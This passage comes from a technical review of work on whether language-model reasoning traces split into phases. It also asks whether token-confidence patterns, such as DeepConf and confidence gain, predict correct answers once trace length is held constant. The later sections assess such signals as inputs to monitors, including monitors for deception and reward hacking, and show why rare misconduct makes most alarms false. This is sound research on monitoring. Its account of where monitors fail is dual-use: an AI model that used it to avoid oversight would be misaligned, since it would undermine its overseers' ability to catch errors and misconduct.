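| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
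| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The last column is a simple calculation. Suppose a system with $K$ states stays put with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to each of the other states equally often. Its distance from an even spread is exactly

$$p-\frac{1}{K}.$$

This formula, calculated from the persistence and the number of states in use, comes within 0.02 of every reported value. The measure therefore rises when a model stays in its states longer or uses more of them. These averages provide little evidence that a reasoning model follows a preferred order of states, such as planning, then computing, then checking.

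The evidence for greater persistence is mixed, despite the paper's title. Persistence rose clearly in the Llama and 32-billion-parameter pairs, hardly changed in Qwen-1.5B, and fell slightly in Qwen-14B. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-8B themselves on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, persistence fell during training.

The difference was clearer in a stricter comparison that used only school-level word problems both versions solved and fixed the number of states at five. The average stretch in one state lasted 8.65 sentences in the reasoning version of Qwen-14B and 2.86 in the base version. In Qwen-1.5B, the figures were 4.73 and 2.18. Accuracy can't explain the difference, since both versions solved every problem, but trace length may still contribute, because a short solution can't contain a long stretch.

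These stretches also seem too long to be phases. If phases last 30 to 50 tokens, or one to two sentences, a state that lasts eight sentences would usually cover several.

### Could the method create the persistence?

Harrasse and colleagues trained CEBRA to place neighbouring sentences close together in its embedding space. Sentences that are close together there are likely to get the same state, so the training itself could make states look persistent.

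They tested this by retraining it on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace. With five states, the reasoning model still had higher persistence and a higher transition measure than its base model in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But the original training had increased persistence in some cases. On the word problems, the retraining lowered persistence from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base version of Qwen-14B, but only from 0.82 to 0.76 for the reasoning version.

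The control is better evidence that base and reasoning models differ than that the states are phases. Random pairs still come from the same trace, so the encoder can learn to group sentences by problem. A trace that stays in its problem's region would then look persistent even if its phase changed at every sentence. A version that used PCA, which isn't trained on pairs, also separated base from reasoning models, but its states were much less persistent. How long a state lasts therefore depends partly on the compression method.

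Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the system. On the word problems, the average stretch in the reasoning version of Qwen-14B shrank from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching system had predicted better than a single linear rule with the sentences in order, but it predicted worse after they were shuffled.

Shuffling shows that order matters, but it destroys slow drift as well as phases. If activations moved from an "early" region to a "late" region as the trace grew, the fitted states would last a long time in the original order and break up after shuffling, even without phases. The test therefore can't distinguish phases from the positional pattern that Gupta and Kumar found. CEBRA may strengthen that pattern, because its training also pushes distant sentences from the same trace apart.

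The gain from switching was also small. In the six pairs of models and benchmarks that Harrasse and colleagues report in detail, switching added 0.035 to 0.064 to $R^2$ for reasoning models and 0.062 to 0.116 for base models. The base model gained more in every pair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training makes discrete states more important. The fitting procedure infers each state from the whole trace, so these gains may overstate how well the states would predict the next sentence while the model is writing.

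### Comparing the states with reasoning stages

Harrasse and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model label each sentence with a reasoning stage, then counted how often sentences from each stage fell into each state. In Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences that deal with uncertainty and 68% of those that check work. In all three models they examined, sentences that give the final answer were concentrated in one state, while sentences that plan or set up the problem were spread more widely across states.

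The states therefore carry some information about stages, particularly about self-monitoring. But these percentages measure recall, and precision could be much lower. Suppose 10% of sentences are checks, and the state contains 68% of the checks and 25% of all other sentences. Only 23% of the sentences in that state would then be checks.

The NMI in this example would be about 0.08. That is low but more than 15 times the maximum Gupta and Kumar found, so the choice of score alone probably doesn't explain why the two results differ.

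### Tests that change the states

Harrasse and colleagues offer three further tests as evidence that the states matter.

In a test they call a state swap, Harrasse and colleagues keep the fitted linear rules but randomly reassign them to states. Predictions get much worse, especially in later layers. They describe this as a causal intervention, but it changes only the fitted equations, not the language model. The procedure fits each rule to the sentences in its own state, so using another state's rule would make predictions worse whenever the rules differ, whatever the states represent.

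Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into the base model does change the network. Every 20 tokens, the program finds the base model's nearest state, looks up the most likely next state in the reasoning model's system, and nudges the activations towards it. Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of the word problems in this set at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46%. On the other benchmarks, the figures ranged from 22% to 33%.

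The comparison with zero exaggerates the effect, because the problems were chosen from those the base model had failed to solve. If the base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, but eight new attempts would solve the problem at least once 34% of the time without any nudge. A fair baseline would run the unmodified model again on the same problems. The states are also persistent, so the most likely next state is usually the current one. Most nudges therefore probably reinforce the current state's rule rather than move the model into a new phase.

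The third test uses the states to choose among attempts. PrefixGuard, as Harrasse and colleagues call it, works as follows:

1. It first learns from past answers which states are associated with failure.
2. For a new problem, the model starts four attempts and stops each at 25% of the token budget.
3. The program scores the four beginnings on their compressed activations and state transitions, with a penalty for time in failure-associated states.
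4. The model finishes the best one and generates some additional attempts, and a fixed scoring rule picks the final answer.

PrefixGuard beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. If the methods were equally good and the settings independent, PrefixGuard would win at least 11 only 0.3% of the time. The size of the gain is less certain, because each setting has only 18 to 50 problems. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, was in a setting where the majority-voting score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Three runs at 100% and one at 50% would produce those figures, so a single bad run could explain the whole gain.

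PrefixGuard also combines several scores with extra attempts and a new selection rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the states. Even if the states do help, they need not match phases, because a state that mixes planning, computing and checking could still help predict success or failure.

### Clusters that follow position

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a simpler method. They split answers from three small instruction-tuned models into steps at explicit textual markers, grouped the steps into five clusters, and counted transitions between clusters to build a Markov chain. They used no phase labels and named the clusters by reading the steps in them.

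Their description of each step makes position hard to separate from function. Let $X_t$ be the matrix of token activations in step $t$. They compute

$$G_t=G_{t-1}+X_t^{\top}X_t$$

and describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$, which measure how much the activations have varied in their main directions so far. Each new step adds to the total, so none of these eigenvalues can ever fall. A late step therefore tends to have larger values than an early one, even if both perform the same calculation, and a trace can't easily return to an early cluster when it resumes computing after a check.

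Yu and colleagues support their names for the clusters by showing that the clusters occur at different average positions, but the way they describe the steps would tend to produce that result anyway. The names also fit the order poorly. On questions about social situations, the "answer synthesis" cluster comes third of five, just before "scenario description".

### States defined by labels

In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025) first defined six states: starting the problem, deducing, using an additional strategy, expressing uncertainty, backtracking and concluding. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each sentence and, separately, each paragraph, and the researchers counted how often one state followed another. On the 10% of labels that two people reviewed, kappa was 0.89.

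This first version describes only the text and makes no claim about the network's internals. A later version by Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues, for ICML 2026, reports that the model's activations also capture the states and transitions. According to Papernotes' third-party summary, *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, the researchers trained classifiers on GPT-4o-mini's labels to identify the current state and predict the next one from the activations at the end of a sentence. The summary gives their accuracy as over 90%.

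That figure suggests that activations contain much more information about phases than an NMI of 0.005 implies. But it needs a baseline, because always guessing the most common state might also score well. A classifier could rely on the same verbal cues that GPT-4o-mini used, so its success wouldn't show that the network itself switches between six modes.

The six states also don't separate the four phases. The "additional strategy" state includes laying out a plan, testing an example and double-checking a calculation, so even a perfect classifier for these states would put planning and much of checking in the same category.

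### Why the results conflict

| Work | Unit | Compression | Use of labels | Main test of the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Sentence | PCA | None for phases | Predicting the next activations |
| Gupta and Kumar | Probably token | Probably PCA | Scoring the states | Matching phases |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Sentence | Trained encoder | Describing the fitted states | Predicting activations and improving answers |
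| Yu and colleagues | Step | 64 eigenvalues | None | Forming clusters that people can interpret |
| Shahariar and colleagues (2026) | Sentence | Trained encoder | Defining the states | Matching labels and steering the model |

The unit of analysis probably explains part of the conflict. Carson and Reisizadeh found that changes from token to token were mostly small and attributed them mainly to syntax. Harrasse and colleagues also avoided single tokens, which they considered too fine-grained to show a mode of reasoning. A token-level system is likely to find token types, as Gupta and Kumar's did. Using sentences removes much of this variation, but position in the trace remains a possible explanation that none of the sentence-level results without predefined states rules out.

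Compression and the measure of success may matter more. Suppose one direction in the activations perfectly separates checking from computing and has a variance of 1, while 40 unrelated directions each have a variance of 100. PCA with 40 directions would discard the only one that matters for finding phases. Even without PCA, predicting that direction perfectly would explain only 0.025% of the total variance. Using a switching system's states for phases would therefore barely improve its predictions of the activations. Its predictions would improve more if the states tracked whatever changes the large directions, such as the topic, the position in the trace, or the switch between prose and formulas.

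Predictive states are therefore not the same as named phases. A two-state system that separates sentences full of numbers from the rest might predict the next activations quite well, because calculations often follow one another. But it would group arithmetic checks with computing. A system with more states might divide the calculations by length or position and still not separate the checks from computing.

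A fairer test would fit a system to sentence-level activations and check whether its states match independently labelled phases better than dividing each trace into equal parts does. Carson and Reisizadeh, Harrasse and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Individual kinds of reasoning may still have their own directions in the activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason* (2025) derived categories of reasoning by clustering without labels, then made base models perform each kind by adding a vector for it to their activations. This suggests that the categories are behaviours a vector can trigger, but it doesn't show that a trace divides into continuous stretches, each with one kind of reasoning.

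A single number can also be informative if researchers choose it for its meaning. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used synthetic data to find a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the current strategy is to succeed. Activations along this direction differed between responses with and without backtracking, and pushing them towards high value suppressed self-correction. This value is continuous, so a model could become more likely to backtrack as the value falls without first entering a separate state.

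This is the main reason not to rule out confidence just because the activation models failed. Token entropy is also a single number that PCA might not preserve. But it is a less promising candidate than Jiang and colleagues' direction, because it rises whenever the choice of word is uncertain, whereas they built their direction to track whether a strategy is working.

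## Do confidence patterns tell a monitor whether the answer is right?

Confidence patterns help predict whether an answer is right, but much of that help may come from the length of the trace. Traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer, and a monitor can count tokens without seeing any probabilities. When Mallappa adjusted the best-known confidence score for length in one small model, the score no longer had a detectable relation to correctness. Methods that follow how confidence changes over a trace have done better in partial length checks, but no published work appears to have tested them with the same adjustment.

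These methods summarise the confidence series over fixed windows, equal bins or written steps, so none of them has to find a phase. Even if they predicted correctness well, that wouldn't show that segments of the series match phases such as planning or checking.

### Ranking right traces above wrong ones

Researchers usually score such predictions with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

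$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Bigr).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of trace $i$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong traces. The AUROC is 1 if every right trace scores higher than every wrong one, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 if wrong traces tend to score higher.

Differences in difficulty between problems can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gets nine of ten traces right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one. A score that gives every easy trace a 2 and every hard trace a 1 doesn't separate right traces from wrong ones on the same problem. Its AUROC over all twenty traces is still 0.90, because 81 of the 100 right-wrong pairs match a right easy trace with a wrong hard one, and 18 are ties, which count as half. If we compare only traces of the same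 problem, AUROC drops to 0.50.

The within-problem figure is the one that matters for choosing among several attempts. A monitor that flags single answers for human review can also use the problem's difficulty, but it could often estimate that from the question alone.

### DeepConf: judging a trace by its weakest stretch

DeepConf is based on the idea that one stretch of bad reasoning can spoil a trace even when its overall average confidence looks fine. Fu and colleagues therefore average confidence over 2,048-token windows and score the trace by the lowest average. One variant uses the mean of the lowest 10% of these averages, and another uses only the average over the final 2,048 tokens.

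In offline use, the model finishes all its traces for a problem. The program then keeps the top 10% or the top 90% by score and chooses the answer by a vote weighted by those scores.

Filtering online, during generation, also saves tokens. The model first finishes 16 warm-up traces, whose scores set a threshold. The strict version sets the threshold so that only the best 10% of warm-up traces stay above it, and the lenient version sets it so that 90% do. The program stops any later trace as soon as its current average confidence falls below the threshold. Such a trace would have failed the offline filter too, because its lowest average can't rise later. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight or when the model has started 512 traces.

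Averaged over four mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025, the online results were as follows:

| Model | Majority vote of 512 | Strict DeepConf | Tokens saved | Lenient DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 87.5% | 70% | 82.9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 81.7% | 54% | 80.9% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 92.6% | 79% | 92.7% | 43% |

DeepConf's token savings are large, but some come from stopping sampling once the votes agree, whereas the majority vote always uses 512 traces. Stopping this way would save tokens even if confidence were uninformative. The accuracy gain comes mostly from DeepSeek-8B.

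The best-known offline result is for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where keeping the top 10% of traces by final confidence raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. The same filter lowered the model's accuracy on another competition from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong traces. They mainly compare their method with majority voting and average confidence, and they don't include a ranking by length.

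### Three ways to use the shape of the series

DeepConf reduces a trace to one low point or one final average, while several newer methods use how confidence changes over the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for example, follows uncertainty through Qwen 2.5's traces on school-level word problems. Average uncertainty fell as the trace went on for both right and wrong answers, and the two groups separated clearly only in some sections of the trace.

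*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) introduces NeuralConf, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a trace's answer is right. Its only input is the trace's last 2,048 token-confidence values. The researchers trained it on traces labeled right or wrong from a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which made 128 attempts at each of 1,200 questions per benchmark. The researchers held out 300 of those questions, with all their traces, for testing.

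NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than DeepConf's scores did, and the end of a trace was more informative than the beginning. But weighting votes by NeuralConf's output changed accuracy little. It rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, or by about two, one and two questions out of 300. DeepConf's strict filter, which keeps 10% of the 128 traces, did worse than plain voting here, scoring between 73.3% and 74.7% on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter leaves too few votes.

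On ReClor, a multiple-choice reasoning test with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf was only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

**Confidence gain.** A simpler method divides each trace into ten equal bins and subtracts the average confidence in the first bin from that in the last:

$$\Delta C=\bar C^{(10)}-\bar C^{(1)},\qquad s=\bar C+\beta\,\Delta C.$$

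A trace's score $s$ is its average confidence $\bar C$ plus this gain multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Each candidate answer's score is the average score of its traces multiplied by the square root of how many there are, so the number of traces matters less than in an ordinary vote. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on DeepSeek-R1-8B, gpt-oss-20B, Gemma-3-27B and QwQ-32B, with 512 traces for each of 120 competition problems.

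| Voting method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.2% |
| Average confidence | 69.8% |
| DeepConf, final 2,048 tokens, top 10% | 72.9% |
| Gain method without the gain | 70.0% |
| Gain method with final confidence only | 70.2% |
| Full gain method | 74.6% |

The change in confidence from start to end evidently matters, since final confidence alone gave almost none of the improvement. The gain method was right and the majority vote wrong on 29 of the 480 combinations of model and problem, and the reverse was true on 3. The gain method's lead over DeepConf is less certain. It was right and DeepConf wrong on 15 combinations, and the reverse was true on 7. A fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 22 flips about 7% of the time.

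The pattern also varies by model. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-8B's confidence rose by 0.97 in right traces and fell by 1.29 in wrong ones. With gpt-oss-20B it rose in both, by 3.13 and 1.74, so accepting every trace with rising confidence would let through most wrong answers too. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning creates the difference, because right traces may start in many ways but all end on the same answer, so training reinforces the end more than the beginning. They left out Qwen3 because its training controls entropy, which they expect to disrupt the pattern.

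*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures how uncertain a model is about its answer as it reasons. After each written step, the method samples five short continuations and computes the entropy of the answers they reach. A trace counts as steadily falling if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share steady | Accuracy, steady | Accuracy, not steady |
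|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

Accuracy fell further with each additional rise in entropy. On MATH-500, it was 43.4% after one rise, 24.2% after two and 9.7% after three or more. In a pilot with 300 problems, the total fall in entropy had no clear relation to correctness, so the number of rises mattered more than the size of the total fall.

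The rule is a crude flag for wrong answers. On GSM8K it would flag 56% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones. On MATH-500 it would flag 84% of the wrong answers and 56% of the right ones. These rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.64, respectively. In the counting trace, answer entropy would rise when the model detects the double counting, so the rule would flag the trace even though its final answer, 47, is correct. If the trace had stopped at the wrong answer, 53, the rule might not flag it.

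These traces are also short, with about five steps and 235 tokens in the pilot. If entropy had a 7% chance of rising at each step, 80% of three-step traces and 65% of six-step traces would be steady, which is close to what Zhao found. At the same rate, only about one in 35,000 traces of 144 steps would be steady. A monitor for long traces would need to measure how often entropy rises instead of whether it ever does.

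### How much of DeepConf's score is length?

Mallappa tested DeepConf's score on 8,000 traces from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used. The model made 16 attempts at each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. The AUROC here compares only attempts at the same problem that reached an answer. If unfinished attempts were included, a score could do well just by detecting traces that ran out of tokens.

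To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length. Mallappa then fitted a single slope to predict the centered score from the centered log length, and used only the residuals in the analysis.

| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
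| DeepConf: lowest 2,048-token average | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Learned mix of fast and slow fluctuations | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

Preferring the shorter trace beat DeepConf's score on MATH500 and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the score was at chance on both benchmarks. Shorter windows helped on MATH500, where one with a time constant of 256 tokens reached 0.684, but not on GSM8K. No smoothing method beat length on either benchmark.

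Controlling for length could hide a real effect. If confusion makes a model both less confident and more long-winded, low confidence is a symptom of confusion even though length explains it statistically. This hardly matters for a monitor, because length is already available and confidence is useful only if it improves predictions beyond what length provides.

### Why a longer trace has a lower minimum

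DeepConf's score is linked to length because of how confidence fluctuates. Any series can be described as a sum of waves, and its spectrum shows how much each frequency contributes to the variance. Independent noise has a flat spectrum. The spectrum of the confidence series falls as frequency rises, with a slope of −0.68 to −0.80 on logarithmic axes. This is close to a 1/f spectrum, which has a slope of −1 and in which slow drifts account for much of the variance.

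Averaging removes fast noise but leaves slow drift. Suppose token confidence has a standard deviation of 4. If the values were independent, averages over 2,048 tokens would have a standard deviation of 4 / √2048 = 0.09. With a slope of −0.8 in a trace of 6,144 tokens, the averages would keep roughly 20% of the original standard deviation, or 0.8. The lowest of three independent averages lies about 0.85 standard deviations below their mean. Going from one window to three would therefore lower the minimum by about 0.08 with independent noise but by about 0.7 with slow drift, even though the model is no less confident overall.

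Mallappa checked this within single traces, which rules out differences between good and bad ones. As the analysed part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average fell by 0.74. Two kinds of altered copy show why:

- Shuffling the tokens keeps every value but destroys the drift. The fall shrank to 0.15.
- Randomising the timing of the waves keeps the spectrum exactly but scrambles the order of events, including any transitions between kinds of work. The fall was 1.10.

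On GSM8K, the real fall was 0.40, compared with 0.75 in the copies with randomised timing. Drift alone is therefore enough to explain the whole effect, without a breakdown in reasoning. Among correct MATH500 traces, length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the lowest average but only −0.08 with plain average confidence.

The spectrum also complicates segmentation. Even correlation that fades within a few tokens delays detection. In a series close to 1/f, correlation lasts much longer, which makes a new phase harder to distinguish from a slow drift.

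### Small signals that length doesn't explain

The 50-token dip in confidence at reflection words such as "Wait" reaches 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average on MATH500 and 1.0 below it on GSM8K. It has the same shape in right and wrong traces, so the dip itself doesn't show whether the model is about to fix a mistake or go wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' view that a run of such words disrupts the reasoning and leads to errors, unless the number of dips matters more than their shape.

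Wrong traces contain slightly more reflection words than right ones. Mallappa counted 6.7 per thousand tokens in wrong traces and 5.8 in right traces on MATH500, and 7.7 and 6.9 on GSM8K. If each reflection word came with a 50-token dip in confidence, the dips would cover up to a third of a wrong MATH500 trace and up to 29% of a right one.

Wrong traces also have more power in confidence fluctuations that last two or three tokens, while right traces have more at a period of about 18 tokens. Used alone, the 18-token band had an AUROC of 0.64 on MATH500 and 0.57 on GSM8K. Since 18 tokens is about the length of a short sentence or an equation, Mallappa suggests that right traces may keep a steadier rhythm from step to step, but didn't test this.

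With the effect of length removed, the fast fluctuations still had an AUROC of about 0.55 for predicting correctness on both benchmarks. Combining them with length worked no better than using length alone, so they are of little practical use so far.

### Stopping weak traces early

Mallappa then simulated a monitor that stops traces when their confidence stays low. For each problem, the monitor used four complete traces to estimate the normal mean and standard deviation of token confidence, then used CUSUM to detect a sustained fall in the other twelve. Stopped traces did not count in the vote. Xu and colleagues' detector instead tracks answer entropy for signs that the model has settled on an answer.

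| Token cost on MATH500 | Fewer traces, no monitor | CUSUM | 2,048-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full cost | 90.0% | at most 88.4% | at most 88.4% |
| 70% of full cost | 90.8% | 89.4% | 88.7% |

Sampling fewer traces was the best way to save tokens on MATH500. Skipping a trace saves all of its tokens, whereas a monitor can save only the tokens that would come after its decision. The differences are small, about three problems out of 200 when using half the tokens. On GSM8K, every method was within 0.6 points of the others, and Mallappa doesn't treat gaps below one point as meaningful.

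### Would a larger model give a different result?

These results come from one small model at one sampling temperature. The AUROC uses only problems with both right and wrong answers, and there were just 31 of these on MATH500 and 96 on GSM8K. The 95% interval for the length-adjusted MATH500 AUROC is 0.372 to 0.607, so the test could have missed a modest signal.

The traces were also shorter than those DeepConf was built for. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so their lowest window average was the same as their overall average. On MATH500, the majority vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection would have gained only one problem. On GSM8K, perfect selection would have gained seven percentage points, but no score helped consistently.

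Larger models show the same relation between length and correctness. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, although the two groups overlapped a lot. *U-Space* also lengthened traces without adding anything that should change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty estimates then rose while others fell, which *U-Space* attributes to how they combine tokens.

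A wider test of voting was also negative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven confidence-weighted methods on five benchmarks with eight models of up to 32 billion parameters, counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning as separate models. None of the 280 combinations beat majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of those.

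Althoubi explains part of this by showing that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Many traces can then agree on the same wrong answer, and modest differences in weight won't change the result of the vote. The direction of a signal can also reverse, as in Qwen3-8B, where a high probability for the answer's tokens predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with it on.

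This doesn't refute the confidence-gain method. Althoubi used eight traces per problem and tested averages, minima and counts rather than changes over a trace. With 5 to 15 traces, Wang, Liu and colleagues still report leads of 0.7 to 2.7 points over majority voting for two models. A study that corrects for 280 tests can easily miss effects of that size.

### Which methods still work when length is held constant?

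| Work | Signal | Length check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Lowest or final 2,048-token average | None in the main comparisons | Unknown for large models; nothing detectable in Mallappa's small one |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned from the last 2,048 values | No length baseline | Unknown |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Rise from first to last tenth | Short and long halves, two of four models | 3.3 to 5.0 points over majority voting |
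| Zhao | Steadily falling answer entropy | Statistical adjustment, pilot only | A weak correlation of 0.18 |

NeuralConf's scores may indirectly reflect trace length. The program pads the start of short traces with zeros. The network ignores the padding when it pools its results, but its input still includes the confident or hesitant opening of any trace under 2,048 tokens, while longer traces have their opening cut off. Liu and colleagues visualised the learned scores using only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, and right and wrong traces still formed more distinct groups than in the raw series. Using only these traces removes the padding clue, but not every other difference between a 2,100-token trace and an 8,000-token one.

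*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests a related method, which samples five traces and picks the one with the fewest sudden jumps in entropy between paragraphs. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, this gave 53% accuracy, compared with 40% for an average trace. But a trace with four times as many paragraphs has about four times as many chances for a sudden jump, so the method favours short traces. The paper compared it with selecting traces by confidence or entropy, but not by length.

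Length, measured by the number of steps, seems to explain only a small part of the link between steadily falling entropy and correct answers. In the pilot, the correlation was 0.20 before adjusting for length and 0.18 after. Even so, ranking problems by step count worked about as well overall as ranking them by how steadily entropy fell. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate as a model answers more of the problems, was 0.310 for step count and 0.311 for steadiness (lower is better). When the model answered 74% of the problems, steadiness did better, with 68.8% accuracy against 65.6% for step count.

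The model got 63% of the pilot's 300 GSM8K problems right, but the full run implies about 90% for the same model and benchmark, so something else in the set-up must have changed. Zhao also collected only one trace per problem, so traces for the same problem can't be compared. The analysis instead adjusted for how often three other attempts agreed, and steady traces still had 2.4 times the odds of being right.

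The confidence-gain method has the best evidence of the four. Wang, Liu and colleagues split each problem's 512 traces into the 256 shortest and the 256 longest and repeated the vote in each half. The method's lead over majority voting was 4.2 points in both halves for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and 3.3 and 5.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 6.6 points for both models with all 512 traces. Length may account for some of the difference, but so may the smaller number of traces. Traces within each half also still vary in length, so the split only partly controls for it.

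The last tenth of a trace also includes the written answer, which tends to be more confident than the thinking. A 500-token answer fills the whole last tenth of a 5,000-token trace but only a quarter of the last tenth of a 20,000-token one. The shorter trace would show a larger gain even if the model's confidence while thinking were identical. Removing the box around the final result changed almost nothing, but the measurement still included the rest of the written answer. Measuring the gain over the thinking alone, with Mallappa's length adjustment, would resolve this, and the 512 traces per problem that Wang, Liu and colleagues have already generated should be enough.

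## How reliable is a segmentation as a monitor's input?

A change detector on answer entropy is reliable enough to help decide when to stop a trace, if the operator can accept losing an occasional right answer. Token confidence might also help a reviewer choose where to start reading. Neither is reliable enough on its own to raise an alarm about misconduct. Apparently no one has published a test of whether segments of a confidence series reveal hallucination, deception or reward hacking. Researchers have tested simpler summaries of token confidence, and most were only modestly better than chance at detecting deception or bad actions.

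### What a mistake costs

A monitor can stop a trace too late and waste tokens, or too early and lose an answer the model would have got right. An operator can compare these losses directly. Xu and colleagues' CUSUM rule saved 1,401 tokens per trace on average and lowered accuracy by 1.28 points, which is one right answer lost for every 109,000 tokens saved. Those tokens are enough for about eight full traces, so stopping early makes sense if eight more traces are worth more to the operator than one right answer. PrefixGuard instead drops weak attempts by their activation states, and its mistakes do less harm because other attempts at the problem remain.

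A reviewer can tolerate many false alarms, since dismissing one takes only a few minutes. The boundaries can be a few sentences off, because the reviewer can read on. Missed passages matter more. Suppose a monitor uses the segmentation to select a fifth of each trace for review. A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors on average, so the segmentation helps only if its fifth contains clearly more. Even if it contains 60%, a reviewer who reads nothing else misses the other 40%.

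A monitor that flags misconduct needs a very low false positive rate, because someone has to investigate each alarm and an accusation may lead the model's operator to withdraw or retrain it. Misconduct is also rare, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

### Rare events make most alarms false

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 traces, of which 1% are bad. It catches 80% of the bad traces and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. That gives 80 true alarms from 100 bad traces and 495 false alarms from 9,900 good ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are for bad traces. Investigating all 575 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 96 hours.

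In general, if a share $\pi$ of traces is bad, the monitor catches a share $r$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% for half of the alarms to be right. If only one trace in 1,000 were bad, the original monitor would raise 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones in 10,000 traces.

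The example is also generous to the monitor. If scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in good and bad traces, catching 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires an AUROC of 0.96. Weaker detectors do much worse at the same false-alarm rate:

| AUROC | Bad traces caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 495 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 24 | 495 | 5% |
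| 0.85 | 43 | 495 | 8% |
| 0.96 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

### When a monitor reports a probability

Some monitors report a probability that the answer is right and leave the decision to the operator. Such a monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: among the traces to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ traces into bins by their predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

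$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

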